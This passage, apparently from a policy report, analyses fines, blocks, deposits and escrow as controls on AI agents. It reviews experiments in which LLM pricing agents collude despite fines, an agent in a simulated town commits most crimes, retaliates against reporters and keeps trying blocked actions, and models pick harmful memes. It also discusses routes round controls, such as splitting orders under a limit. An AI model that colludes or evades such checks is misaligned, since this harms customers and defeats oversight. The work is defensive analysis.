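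Fines had much less effect in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026). Two firms each set prices using a small reasoning model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Each unit cost $1 to make. Competing firms would charge $1.47 and a monopolist $1.93. Over 300 periods, the firms charged $1.67 on average and captured 44 percent of the extra profit available from collusion. When the researchers had the same model act as a "warden" that could fine the firms, the average price fell to $1.64 and their share of the extra profit to 39 percent, a change well within the margin of error.

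These fines were generally a few percent of profit, which is too small for us to learn much about the effect of larger ones. The firms earned about $27.40 a period, against $22.30 under competition. Collusion therefore accounted for roughly 18 percent of their profit, so even a firm that understood the fines perfectly would still have colluded.

A written ban worked less well than the warden. When the researchers told the small model to avoid collusion, the price rose to $1.90 and profits fell, so both customers and firms were worse off. GPT-5.4 responded better to the same kind of instruction, which suggests that the small model's poor result was partly due to confusion about the instruction.

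### One offender and 54 sanctions

In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) tested sanctions in a simulated town of ten agents. All ten ran on one Grok model, which the researchers picked because a Grok town had been the most violent in an earlier simulation. The agents could work, talk, vote and recharge their energy, and four of their 39 tools let them commit crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson. The researchers conducted four studies with 79 main runs in total, and published their hypotheses and methods before each study began.

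In the second study, agents could report a crime only at the police station, and few did. Over five runs, agents committed 191 crimes with no enforcement and about 265 under each of two systems of sanctions. In five more runs, the software blocked all calls to the four crime tools, and agents committed no crimes.

The third study tested sanctions more fairly by letting agents report crimes from anywhere. In one version, proof depended on witnesses, and a report succeeded about as often as police in New South Wales clear such crimes. In the other, every action left a signed entry in a record, which the victim could use as proof. Agents proved 42 percent of their reports with witnesses and 92 percent with the record, where the remaining 8 percent matched no crime. There were 154 crimes with witness proof and 118 with the record.

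One agent, Anchor, committed 86 percent of those crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. After half of all sanctions, the sanctioned agent committed another crime on its next turn, within about one game hour. Anchor's profile called for it to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its written reasoning it treated a report as more conflict. A sanction gives an agent with that goal little reason to stop. Offenders also attacked the agents who had reported them, 32 times in the third study.

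The other nine agents look more like the offenders in Becker's theory. In the second study they committed 39 crimes with no enforcement, 18 with witness proof and 9 with the signed record. In the third they committed 28 with witnesses and 11 with the record. They received only three sanctions in that study, so if enforcement changed their behaviour, it did so mainly through the threat of sanctions. The prompt for the signed-record version also told the agents that a reported crime is always proven, which may have mattered more than the proof itself. These results are at most suggestive, because each version had only five runs and the runs differed widely.

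The expected penalty was too small to deter even an agent that weighed it against the gain. Hyland-Wood and colleagues estimate that an intimidation gained an agent 80 points of Influence, a score that also set its wages, and that a proven report took away 210. Agents reported about one crime in three, so the expected penalty was about 69 points when the signed record made proof certain and 34 when proof depended on witnesses. For the penalty to match the gain, agents would have had to report 38 percent of intimidations with the signed record, or 78 percent with witnesses.

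The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether an adequate sanction deters an ordinary agent, but it is better evidence that sanctions cannot be relied on to stop an agent whose instructions favour the offence. The results all come from one Grok model in runs of two or three game days. The researchers also have a stake in the outcome and had no reason to make sanctions look good, since two of them designed the CoordX protocol that keeps the signed record and all three designed the system that refuses actions. They did publish their code and report every run, which helps.

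### Penalties from other players

Experiments on people give a reason to expect more from penalties. In a public-goods game, each of four players receives 20 tokens a round and decides how many to put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player, so the group gains from contributions but each player does better by keeping their tokens. People usually contribute less as the game goes on. If players can pay one token to take three away from another player, contributions recover, and by the final round they are about 12 tokens higher than without punishment.

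In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran this game with six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model. Punishment slightly lowered final contributions at every size, by 0.25 to 2.3 tokens. This was partly because, at three of the six sizes, agents that contributed more received clearly more punishment.

The agents may also not have known that anyone had punished them. The contribution prompts that Teo reproduces list past contributions and earnings but not punishment received. At best, an agent could have inferred it from a drop in its earnings. People in such experiments know what they have lost and often resent it. This comparison therefore doesn't show that language models ignore penalties they can see.

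### Does a penalty make harmful choices more likely?

Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) report in *MemeEconomy* that agents choose harm more often just after a penalty. Ten models picked memes to post in simulated online communities and earned "karma", a score based on votes. Some memes were harmful, such as those containing slurs or mocking a disability. The simulation removed 30 percent of harmful posts and deducted karma for them. In a tournament among the models, agents chose a harmful meme 63.3 percent of the time after a removal and 34.5 percent of the time after a round without one.

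The penalty may not have caused this gap. Gemma3-27B chose harmful memes in 92 percent of its rounds and had 25 percent of its posts removed, while Qwen3-235B chose them in 22 percent and had 17 percent removed. Models that favour harmful memes anyway therefore account for more of the rounds that follow a removal, which would make harmful choices more common in those rounds even if removals had no effect on behaviour.

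The final standings allow a rough estimate of how much of the 29-point gap comes from differences between the models. If each model had a constant rate of harmful choices and never reacted to a removal, then at their actual removal rates the models would choose harm about 50 percent of the time after a removal and 45 percent otherwise. If the simulation had removed only harmful posts, the figures would be 60 and 44 percent. Differences between the models thus explain between 5 and 16 points of the gap. The rest could be a reaction to the penalty, such as gambling to win back lost karma, but it could also reflect chance or a run of events with tempting harmful memes.

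Some posts were removed for reasons other than harm. At a 30 percent removal rate, Qwen3-235B should have lost about 6.5 percent of its posts for harmful content, but it lost 17 percent in total. The simulation also removed memes from communities that ban them, which probably accounts for most of the difference. Because the simulation picks at random which harmful posts to remove, a cleaner test would compare each model's next choice after a harmful post was removed with its next choice after a harmful post stayed up.

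Sakib and colleagues provide better evidence in a separate experiment. When they told the models that the chance of removal had risen from 30 to 50 percent, harmful choices rose by 6 percentage points in the ordinary condition and by 2 when the models faced elimination for earning too little karma. Both margins of error rule out a fall of more than about 3 points. However, when they lowered the chance to 20 percent, models facing elimination chose harmful memes 8 to 17 percentage points more often, so agents did respond to the risk of removal in some circumstances.

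What makes this odd is that harmful memes were already a bad bet. If $b$ is a meme's base karma, a harmless post in the right community earns $6b$. A harmful one earns $6b$ if it survives and loses $4b$ if it doesn't, for an average of

$$0.7 \times 6b + 0.3 \times (-4b) = 3b$$

Harmful memes had slightly higher base karma, but not nearly enough to make up the difference. The models had to guess how much karma each meme would earn, and they seem to have overestimated it for shocking ones. A larger penalty does little to deter an agent that misjudges the gain.

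### Training an agent on the penalty

The agents in these experiments encountered the penalties only through their prompts and histories. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) instead trained small models by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat choices that earned a high reward. Their main pricing agent, Qwen3-0.6B, did not respond to its rival before training. They trained it against a program that copied its last price, so any price cut brought a matching cut in the next period. The training credited each price with later profits as well as immediate ones, so the rival's response counted against the original cut. In all three training runs, the model learned to keep its price high.

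Deterrence worked here, but it hurt customers, because it kept the model from offering them a lower price. The effect also outlasted the penalty. When Tran and Yu paired the trained model with a copy of itself, the model kept its price high even though the copy never responded to price cuts, so undercutting would have been profitable. A safety habit of this kind might survive a lapse in monitoring, but an agent that acts from habit may not respond to a doubled fine.

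The models also learned only from actions they tried fairly often. None discovered on its own that a costly price war would stop a cheating rival, although the war would have been profitable. To teach an agent that a rare and serious breach is expensive, a developer would therefore have to make the agent commit that breach repeatedly in simulation. Even then, the agent may not apply the lesson broadly. When Tran and Yu forced price wars during training, the models in three of four runs waged them only in situations similar to the forced ones.

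### Why the results differ

The experiments differed in the penalty they used, how the agent learned about it, and what the agent was trying to achieve.

| Experiment | Penalty | How the agent learned of it | Did it count against the agent's goal? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | 35 to 100% of a round's profit | A notice in every round | Yes | Much less collusion |
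| *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* | A few percent of profit | Lower profits | Yes | Little change |
| Hyland-Wood and colleagues | More than the gain, but only for proven reports | It could read the sanction | Not for the main offender | The main offender carried on |
| Teo | Three tokens per punishment point | At most, lower earnings | The prompt gave no goal | Slightly lower contributions |
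| Sakib and colleagues | Lost karma | A warning in the prompt, then lost karma | Yes | No fall when removals became more likely |
| Tran and Yu | A rival's matching price cut | Repeated experience in training | Yes | The agent stopped undercutting |

Fines worked best where they were large, where the agent saw them and where they reduced something it was told to maximise. Memory probably matters too. The notices in *Institutional AI* repeated a firm's record in every round, so the model did not have to remember it. Many deployed agents start each task from the same prompt. If the dental practice's purchasing agent does too, last week's fine will not affect this week's orders unless the operator adds it to the prompt.

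This account is a guess based on comparing experiments that also differ in their models and games. No experiment separately varied whether the agent could see the fine, how the fine figured in its goal, and what it could remember. *MemeEconomy* also doesn't fit the account well, since its agents knew about the removals and had reason to care about karma.

### Charging the operator, changing the agent or blocking the action

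Anchor is a good argument for charging the operator, because its profile did not change after 54 sanctions. A person who had to pay for those sanctions could have deleted the line about conflict in a minute, replaced the model, or switched the agent off. None of the experiments fined an operator, so they offer no direct evidence that charging operators works. The case rests on the economics of accidents, which is a separate matter from what an operator owes by law. It is weaker when the operator is anonymous or judgment-proof.

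Charging the operator also lets the operator pass the penalty on to the agent. If notices about fines make a particular model more careful, an operator facing a $2,500 forfeiture has good reason to use them. If they don't, the operator is better placed than a regulator to find that out and try something else.

A developer can change the agent more directly. In the price-setting study, researchers altered the model's internal activity while it reasoned, pushing it towards patterns associated with competitive pricing. The average price fell to $1.49, almost the competitive level and far lower than with the warden. Other language models that read the agent's reasoning rated it about equally collusive whether the agent's prices were competitive or close to monopoly levels. An adjudicator would have to judge such an agent by its prices, because its reasoning would not reveal the difference.

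Writing a fine into the agent's goal can lead it to treat a prohibition as a fee. Suppose the operator tells the purchasing agent that each unapproved order above $500 carries a $100 fine. The agent then comes out $300 ahead if it breaks the rule to get a bulk discount that saves $400. Threats can also backfire. In another experiment, Sakib and colleagues told models in calm language that they would be eliminated if they missed a karma target, and harmful choices rose from 30 to 39 percent. An operator that threatens to retire its sales agent for missing a revenue target may get more breaches.

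Blocking an action does not require knowing what the agent wants. Hyland-Wood and colleagues' signed-record system refused 341 attempted crimes in 18 runs and let none through. The agents kept trying, and Anchor made most of the attempts in the first two studies. In one run where the software allowed a limited number of intimidations, the agents used them up and then started punching. Similarly, an agent blocked from placing single orders above $500 could place six orders of $500, so the block has to catch those too. A block also can't stop an agent from misleading the practice manager into approving a purchase, because the message breaks no rule that a simple program can check. The experiment did not measure how much useful work a block prevents, which matters more for a purchasing agent than for the town, where the blocked actions were crimes.

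For the glove order, blocking unapproved charges is the best first step, since a program can recognise them before any money moves. The operator should pay if it disables the block or if the agent finds a way around it. A jump in refused attempts could also trigger an inspection before the practice loses anything. In one of Hyland-Wood and colleagues' runs, the software refused 93 attempts, compared with 4 to 14 in the other four runs of that group. Fining the agent is worth trying where the operator can measure whether it helps, but there is too little evidence to make it the only safeguard.

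### When the party running the block cheats

A block's reliability depends on who runs it. In their fourth study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the ten agents among three organisations. The organisation that owned Anchor also hosted the platform, where it blocked crimes, kept the only log and judged every complaint. In five runs with an honest host, there were no crimes.

The researchers then programmed the host to cheat. It let its own agents' crimes through, deleted them from the log and filed false reports against the other organisations' agents. Anchor committed 71 crimes. The host upheld none of the 42 complaints that agents filed about them, but it upheld all 55 of its own false reports and sanctioned an innocent agent each time. The victims complained more on the second day than on the first, although no complaint had succeeded, and nobody proposed expelling any of the cheating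 organisation's agents.

In the alternative design, each organisation kept its own copy of the signed record and checked every action against the agreed rules. An action went through only if both of the other organisations accepted it, and no organisation could vote on a complaint against its own agent. The same cheats then produced no crimes and no false convictions. The researchers expected this, because the rules gave the cheating organisation no vote on its own agents' actions. They tested only one cheat among three organisations, using a fixed script, and the agents had no way to attack the record itself. Two organisations cheating together might be able to convict an innocent agent of the third.

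A shared record did no better than an honest central host, so it is worth the extra overhead mainly where the parties have no outsider they all trust. The dental practice probably has one. If the software firm runs the approval check, keeps the only order log and rules on complaints, it has the same powers as the cheating host. If the card company runs the check and the practice keeps its own record of approvals, the firm can't hide an unapproved order by editing its log.

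## Setting and holding safety deposits

A card company can block an order above $500 because the charge shows the amount, but the charge doesn't show whether the software firm tested its agent before switching to a new model. A deposit suits requirements like testing because the firm can keep working but could lose money if someone later discovers that it skipped the test.

Suppose the firm supplies its purchasing agent to several hundred dental practices, and its contracts require an outside security test before each new version goes live. The test costs $10,000, which the firm saves by skipping it. The parties need to agree on how large the deposit is, how long it stays locked and who receives it if the firm forfeits it.

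### From registration to return

At registration, the deposit holder records who owns the deposit and which agents it covers. The holder should verify the owner's identity against a company registration or a bank account, because an operator that can come back under a new name risks little more than the money it has locked up. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) describes a design for a market where agents with different owners hire one another, using two deposits. The owner pays the first when an agent joins and gets it back when the agent leaves with no open jobs. The owner locks up the second each time the agent wins a job.

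A bank, a law firm or a smart contract can hold the deposit. Cash is safer than a token the operator issued, because news of a serious breach could make the token worthless just as the operator forfeits it.

A deposit must stay locked long enough for somebody to find a breach. If the lock is short, the owner can leave before anyone can penalise it (Alston, Bugge and Lehr, 2025, *Automated Penalty Institutions on Staked Blockchain Networks*). A very long lock turns the deposit into something like an entry fee, because money returned in the distant future is worth little today. OpenAI reported the Medicare breach 83 days after it happened, so a 90-day lock after the end of the work would barely have covered it. Locking up $50,000 for those 90 days costs about $986 at 8 percent a year.

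After an accusation, the holder freezes the disputed sum while the adjudicator hears both sides, as in the glove case. Under AgentCity's schedule for proven faults, an agent's owner loses 50 units for a missed deadline, 500 for running code that differs from the registered code, and the whole deposit if the agent's fault ends the project. If nobody makes an accusation by the end of the wait, the holder returns the money.

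Who receives a forfeited deposit affects who makes accusations. Paying the victim compensates for harm and rewards reporting, but it also rewards false reports. Paying whoever finds the breach attracts investigators, but an operator that expects to be caught can report itself through a second account and, if the reward is half the deposit, recover half the penalty. Ethereum, a large blockchain whose operators post deposits, destroys most of the money, so hardly anyone profits from an accusation and victims get no compensation.

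AgentCity sends half of forfeited deposits to a treasury and half to an insurance pool. Ruan and Zhang estimate that under the default settings the treasury takes in $51,000 a month and pays out $98,700. Managers of a treasury that is short of money have a reason to uphold weak accusations, so somebody else should decide the cases.

### Deriving the minimum deposit

The minimum follows from the deterrence condition, with the deposit $D$ as the penalty, $G$ as the gain from a breach and $p$ as the chance that the breach ends in forfeiture. If the firm keeps its gain even when the adjudicator finds the breach, the condition requires

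$$D \ge \frac{G}{p} = \frac{10{,}000}{0.2} = 50{,}000$$

for a gain of $10,000 and a 20 percent chance of detection. If the adjudicator also makes the firm hand over the gain, the firm keeps it only when nobody finds out. The average profit is then $(1-p)G - pD$, and the minimum falls to

$$D \ge \frac{1-p}{p}\,G = \frac{0.8}{0.2}\times 10{,}000 = 40{,}000$$

Recovering the gain always lowers the minimum deposit by exactly $G$, which is a small reduction when detection is rare. Recovery also works only if the firm still has the $10,000.

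A deposit costs money even for a firm that runs every test. Locking up $50,000 for 30 days at 8 percent a year costs about $329. A 0.5 percent chance that the adjudicator wrongly takes the deposit would add $250 on average. The total of $579 is small compared with a $10,000 test, but it would drive out an operator whose contract earns $500 a month.

Wrongful forfeitures also weaken deterrence slightly, as the Polinsky and Shavell formula implies. If $q$ is the chance of losing the deposit while complying, the minimum deposit rises to $G/(p-q)$, or about $51,300 here.

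These formulas cover a single breach. Suppose the firm releases five versions before an auditor checks any of them, and saves $50,000 by skipping the test each time. The chance that the auditor discovers at least one missing test is 67 percent, but the firm can lose its $50,000 deposit only once, so its expected loss is about $33,600. The deposit would have to be about $74,400 to make skipping the tests unprofitable. If the auditor checks each release before the next one, $50,000 is enough, because each new breach puts the whole deposit at risk again.

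### When no affordable deposit is large enough

If the chance of detection falls from 20 to 2 percent, the minimum deposit rises to $500,000. Locking it for 30 days costs $3,288, and the same 0.5 percent risk of wrongful forfeiture costs $2,500. A compliant firm therefore pays $5,788 a month to show that it runs a test costing $10,000. Wrongful forfeitures also weaken deterrence, because a firm can lose its deposit even if it complies, and this raises the minimum to about $667,000. If compliant firms lost their deposits as often as firms in breach, even a very large deposit would not deter breaches.

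Spending on detection therefore often achieves more than raising the deposit. An audit programme that restored the 20 percent chance of detection would save each compliant firm about $5,200 a month in deposit costs, so it would be worthwhile if it cost less than that.

A different problem arises when the harm is far larger than the deposit. Suppose an untested version has a 1 percent chance of leaking patient records from all the practices, which would cause $20 million of harm, and testing cuts that chance to 0.1 percent. The test prevents $180,000 of expected harm, well over its cost. But if the firm forfeits its $50,000 deposit only after a leak, testing reduces its expected forfeiture by $450, so the firm will skip the test. To make testing worthwhile for the firm, a deposit forfeited only after leaks would have to be about $1.1 million, even if every leak led to forfeiture.

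By contrast, a $50,000 deposit is enough if the firm forfeits it for omitting the test, as in Shavell's comparison of penalties for acts and for harm. It would cover only 1/400 of the damage if a leak occurred.

### AgentCity's sizing equations

AgentCity's formula for the deposit on a job is a version of $G/p$ with two refinements. If the job is worth $V$ and a dishonest agent could take a share $\delta$ of that value, the minimum is

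$$D_{\min} = \frac{\delta V}{P_{\text{eff}} \times r}$$

where $P_{\text{eff}}$ is the chance of detection and $r$ is the share of the deposit that the agent's owner then forfeits. For a $100,000 job that an agent could steal in full, Ruan and Zhang use 80.5 percent for detection and 33 percent for forfeiture, which gives $376,259. They recommend tripling this to allow for errors in the estimates, so the owner would lock about $1.13 million to do $100,000 of work. Much of that comes from taking only a third of the deposit. If a proven theft cost the owner all of it, about $124,000 would be enough before the safety margin.

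| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an honest checker spots a subtle manipulation | 50% | Assumed, as the middle of a range |
| Share of checkers willing to collude | 12% | From a formula with assumed inputs |
| Overall chance of detection | 80.5% | Calculated from the two values above |
| Share of deposit forfeited | 33% | Chosen by the designers |
| Minimum deposit on a $100,000 job | $376,259 | Calculated |
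| Safety margin | 3 times | Recommended allowance for error |

No experiment has tested any of these values. Ruan and Zhang registered their hypotheses in advance and planned runs with up to 1,000 agents, but they report only small pilot studies, with five agents and mock contracts.

The detection rate is probably too high. Three other agents check each result, and two votes out of three decide. The calculation counts a theft as detected if honest checkers are in the majority and at least one of them objects, but a lone objector would be outvoted two to one. If at least two of the three must object, detection falls to about 41 percent and the minimum deposit rises to about $738,000. Ruan and Zhang also consider the case where all the checkers make the same mistakes, as they might if they ran on one model. Under their own voting assumption, detection then falls to 48 percent and the minimum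 deposit is $631,145.

The 12 percent figure is even weaker. It comes from a formula in which a registration deposit worth $2.50 cuts the share of willing colluders from 90 percent to 12 percent. It is hard to see why $2.50 would deter so many colluders hoping to steal $100,000.

Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that the prototype's 38-cent deposit for a low-risk job deters only thefts of less than about 10 cents. For attacks the checkers can never detect, such as some ways of wasting computing resources, they suggest rate limits and monitoring for unusual payments instead of deposits.

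The registration deposit is also meant to discourage false identities. For serious use, Ruan and Zhang suggest 10 percent of a job's value per agent, so ten false identities would tie up the full value of the job. But the attacker gets that money back unless someone exposes the scheme. On a $100,000 job, locking up the deposits for 30 days at 8 percent annual interest would cost the attacker only $658 for ten votes or ten fake customers.

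### Reputation as a reason to cheat

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) shows why a good reputation may increase the deposit an operator needs. In its model, a better record brings an agent more business. In each period the agent either works honestly for a fee or takes its clients' money, forfeits its deposit and starts again under a new name. More business gives the agent more future fees to lose, which could reduce the deposit needed, but it also increases the money it can take, which could raise the deposit.

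For each dollar of business, let $\theta$ be the share that the agent could steal, $\kappa$ the deposit and $f$ the fee. Let $a$ be the cost of locking up one dollar for one period, and $\beta$ the value today of a dollar received next period. When reputations change slowly, the temptation to cheat rises with reputation if

$$(\theta-\kappa)(1-\beta) - f + a\kappa > 0$$

The temptation to steal grows with reputation when the gain from stealing, minus the lost deposit, exceeds all future fees on the same business, minus the cost of keeping the deposit locked.

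In one of the paper's numerical settings, the agent can steal 70 percent of the money it handles, earns a 6 percent fee and values next period's dollar at 90 cents. If the busiest possible agent handles $1,000 a period, starting again costs $50. With no deposit, an agent that handles $300 a period expects fees worth $180 in total, while cheating is worth about $165, so it stays honest. An agent whose good reputation brings it $1,000 a period expects fees worth $600, while cheating is worth about $655, so it steals.

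A 20 percent deposit solves the problem here. If locking up capital costs 3 percent per period, honesty is worth $540 to the busier agent and cheating is worth about $455.

A larger deposit can also weaken the incentive to be honest if capital is expensive enough. In another of the paper's settings, the agent can steal 99 percent of the business it handles, the fee is 10 percent, a dollar next period is worth 95 cents today, and locking up capital costs 7.5 percent a period. Ignoring the costs of starting again, an agent with $1,000 of business and no deposit gets $2,000 from honesty and $990 from cheating, a difference of $1,010. With a $500 deposit, it gets $1,250 from honesty and $490 from cheating, so the difference shrinks to $760. This happens because keeping the $500 locked for as long as the agent works costs $750 in today's money, which is more than the $500 it would forfeit by cheating.

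Above the turning point, $a = 1-\beta$, a larger deposit can increase the temptation to cheat for an agent with enough business. In the example, however, honesty still pays more than cheating with the deposit in place. Gatta and colleagues prove that when reputations barely change, a larger deposit never makes unprofitable cheating profitable. The proof assumes that the deposit is smaller than what the agent could steal and that locking a dollar costs less than the fee on a dollar of business. It does not apply if deposits are so expensive that honest work loses money.

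The perverse effect is probably rare for cash deposits at ordinary interest rates. At 8 percent a year, locking up a dollar for a month costs about 0.7 cents. The operator would have to value next month's dollar at more than 99.3 cents, which is unlikely for a small firm that might close or lose its main customer. Gatta and colleagues suggest lowering the cost by paying interest on deposits or accepting assets with few other uses. Paying interest is better, because an owner may not mind losing an asset that is hard to use or sell.

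In the model, a larger deposit also makes extra business less profitable for firms that never cheat, so they spend no more, and possibly less, on the quality that would attract it. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest deposit that prevents cheating. This recommendation conflicts with AgentCity's threefold margin, which is based on the idea that a larger deposit is safer.

All of these results are theoretical, and the model assumes that an agent that cheats always forfeits its deposit. That is reasonable when an agent steals its clients' money, since the clients will notice, but much less so when it skips a security test, which is harder to detect. If a cheating agent lost its deposit only one time in five, the deposit would deter less but cost just as much to hold.

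In the model, an agent is also more tempted to cheat if it would keep much of its good reputation afterward than if it would have to rebuild it from nothing. In the numerical results, making cheaters start over generally reduced the range of situations in which cheating was profitable.

### What Ethereum can prove

Deposits have had their largest trial on blockchains. On Ethereum, computers called validators propose new blocks of transactions and vote on which blocks are valid. Each validator's owner locks up a deposit, usually 32 units of the currency, ETH. The network can take part of it, and remove the validator, for three faults:

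- proposing two different blocks for the same position in the chain;
- casting two different votes on the same stretch of the chain;
- casting a vote whose range overlaps an earlier vote in a forbidden way.

Validators sign every message, so two contradictory messages with the same validator's signature are complete proof of a violation. The adjudicator can be a short program, since there is no need to establish why the validator sent them. Being offline costs the owner a little money for as long as it lasts, but the network treats it as poor service instead of a possible attack.

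Alston and colleagues put the basic penalty for a contradiction at 1 ETH, but an upgrade in May 2025 cut it to less than 0.01 ETH for a typical validator. The larger threat is a further penalty that grows with the number of other validators caught around the same time, because thousands acting together could rewrite the network's records, while one faulty validator can do almost nothing. The owner of a removed validator must wait to withdraw the rest of the deposit, and loses more of it during the wait. The owner can then rejoin under a new identity, because the network doesn't know who owns which validator.

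Forfeitures are rare. Public records showed roughly 500 slashed validators by late 2025, out of more than a million that had taken part since 2020. Many of these slashings seem to have been accidental. In September 2025, the network slashed about 40 validators in one incident, apparently because operators had run copies of the same validator on two systems. Alston and colleagues report that the risk of such accidents led professional operators to build safeguards, and that some advertise that they have never been penalized.

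This is good evidence that automatic forfeiture can work for years at large scale, and some evidence that it makes operators more careful. It is weaker evidence of deterrence because nobody has run the same network without penalties for comparison. The low count could also mean that few validators could gain anything by contradicting themselves.

It also provides little evidence about safety. Ethereum's rules protect the consistency of its records and, to a lesser extent, uptime. A validator that correctly records the proceeds of a theft breaks none of these rules. Similarly, an AI agent could stay online and keep perfect logs while leaking patient records.

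The method can still work for some safety requirements. Suppose the software firm must sign a notice whenever it releases a version, and the notice must include the outside tester's signature for that version. A program can then take the deposit if a notice lacks the tester's signature. The missing signature would prove that the firm had skipped the test, but the program could not check whether a signed test was any good. If the firm could release a version without a notice, somebody would still have to check which version was running.

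A penalty that grows with the number of simultaneous offenders is harder to carry over to AI agents. If a hundred operators rent the same model and an update makes all their agents misbehave, each operator would be punished for the developer's decision. The penalty would at least give operators a reason not to all use the same model.

Blockchains also offer little guidance on the right level of penalty. Alston and colleagues surveyed networks among the 100 largest by market value, plus a few others, and found penalties for harmful acts that ranged from less than 2 percent of the deposit to all of it. Penalties for being offline were mostly well below 1 percent. They consider careful design, imitation and chance as possible explanations for the differences, but could not tell from their data which was right.

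### Faults that need a human judgement

Two signed messages cannot prove whether a security test was thorough or an agent's advice was reckless. A few blockchain projects have tried to attach deposits to questions like these. On a network called Q, a constitution sets out the grounds for a penalty, and people called root nodes decide whether to impose one and how large to make it. Root nodes apply for the role, often by giving their real names and describing their expertise. Alston and colleagues found this arrangement too uncommon to compare its results with those of automatic penalties.

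Restaking services let people who have already locked ETH on Ethereum pledge the same ETH to other services, which can take it under their own rules. EigenLayer, the best-known restaking service, has proposed a remedy for faults that people can recognise but a program cannot prove. A challenger creates a new version of EigenLayer's own token that leaves out the accused party's holdings, and the token's users decide which version to treat as genuine. Symbiotic, a competitor, lets a deposit pool appoint a "resolver" who can veto a forfeiture.

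Splitting a token might work for a public scandal that thousands of people can assess, but it is far too disruptive for a dispute over one firm's security test, where the evidence is in private files. A veto protects the innocent from a faulty program, but the resolver needs the same access to evidence as any other adjudicator. So do the staked voting panels discussed in the section on adjudicators.

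Restaking also makes deposits harder to size. An owner who pledges one $50,000 deposit to five services can profit from cheating all five at once but lose the deposit only once. EigenLayer's current rules address this by letting an owner reserve part of a deposit for a single service. A scheme for AI agents would need a similar rule, and whoever holds the deposit would need to check that the same money hasn't been pledged elsewhere.

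### A registry that runs without deposits

ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents on blockchains, shows what can happen when identities and ratings cost almost nothing. It launched in January 2026 and defines separate registries for agents' identities, clients' ratings and independent checks of agents' work. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. The registry for independent checks, which could have used deposits, was not yet running on any of the three.

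| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and a listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as possible false identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents with no rating left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

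Most of the registered agents had little more than a name. The paper's abstract calls the listed services "live", but the count includes any agent whose file declares a service, so the share of agents with a working service may be even lower.

Anyone except an agent's owner or authorised operator can rate the agent without posting a deposit or proving they have used it. Owners can get around the ban by opening a second account. Almost 99 percent of ratings on Ethereum, and an even higher share on the other two chains, came with no evidence of a payment or a task. The registry's built-in score is a plain average, and reviewers can enter almost any number. Xiong and colleagues calculate that a single rating of about minus 155,000 would cut the score of the most-rated agent, which has 1,552 ratings, from 99.9 to zero.

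They flagged reviewers as possible false identities when the accounts had received their first funds from the same source. Customers of one exchange could also share a source, so the true shares may be lower. However, the largest groups also posted the same scores with the same labels across many agents, which looks more like automation than independent opinion.

Xiong and colleagues recommend that reviewers put up a deposit and lose it if a dispute goes against them, and that the cost rise with the rating's influence. By the formula above, a reviewer who earns $10 for a false rating and has a 5 percent chance of losing a dispute would need a deposit of at least $200. Few honest customers would lock up $200 to review a $1 purchase. Requiring proof of payment with each rating would be cheaper for them, though an agent's owner could still pay the agent through a second account and get most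 of the money back.

Even genuine ratings would reveal little about safety. Reviewers choose their own labels, and common ones include "reachable", "personality" and "revenues". A few ratings on Base are labelled "safety-score", but the standard does not define what that score measures or its range.

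## Holding payment until the work is verified

A deposit penalises the software firm only if somebody discovers that it skipped the security test. With escrow, the firm isn't paid until it proves the test was done, so nobody has to look for a violation. Suppose 200 dental practices each pay $300 a month, and a third party holds the first month's fees for each new version until the outside tester's signed report arrives. The firm then needs a $10,000 test to collect $60,000. If the report takes 30 days, the wait costs the firm about $395 in interest at 8 percent a year.

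But the firm can't lose more than the fees in escrow, and escrow doesn't protect anything else the practice hands over, such as access to its bank account. The Agentic Risk Standard (ARS), which Hua and colleagues published in April 2026, therefore treats a job differently if the agent must handle the user's money before anyone can check the result.

### Jobs that risk only the fee

If an agent produces a bad slide deck, the user normally loses only the price of the deck. For jobs like this, ARS uses escrow alone. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft Ethereum standard, sets out a minimal version of escrow. The client locks the fee in a smart contract and the operator submits the work. An evaluator named at the start then either releases the fee or refunds it, and nobody can appeal the decision. If the deadline passes without a decision, anyone can trigger the refund.

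The client may name itself as the evaluator, and can then reject good work after receiving a copy. In the standard's reference code, an outside evaluator can earn a percentage of the fee for approving the work but nothing for rejecting it, which biases it toward approval. Paying the same amount for either decision would remove that bias.

A program can replace the evaluator if the parties can state the goal precisely. In an example from *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a travel agent must book a hotel for each of three nights and obtain a visa. It may spend at most $2,000, book only hotels rated 7 or higher, and share personal data only with the consulate. The agent must attach a mathematical proof to each action, and a small program blocks any action whose proof fails. When the agent proves that it has met the goal, the contract releases the escrow without anyone's approval. If the deadline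 passes first, the client gets a refund.

*TessPay* (2026) describes a weaker test, in which the escrow contract checks for cryptographic evidence that the agent made the model and software calls it reported. This would catch an agent that did no work, but it could miss one that booked the wrong week, because that agent could still produce valid evidence of the booking.

Escrow also has to end at some point, but *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) notes that errors may come to light long after a task is marked complete. A traveller, for example, may discover a bad booking only on arrival. In *Agentic Settlement Protocol*, Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026) propose a time-limited hold, a later step that takes the payment, and a refund calculated by the seller's booking system. They work for XDC AI, a company in this business. A simpler option is to release most of the fee on delivery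 and hold back a tenth for a few months, as construction contracts often do.

### Jobs where the agent handles the user's money

An agent that exchanges currency must receive the user's money before it can make the exchange. Holding the agent's fee in escrow does little to protect that money, which ARS calls the principal.

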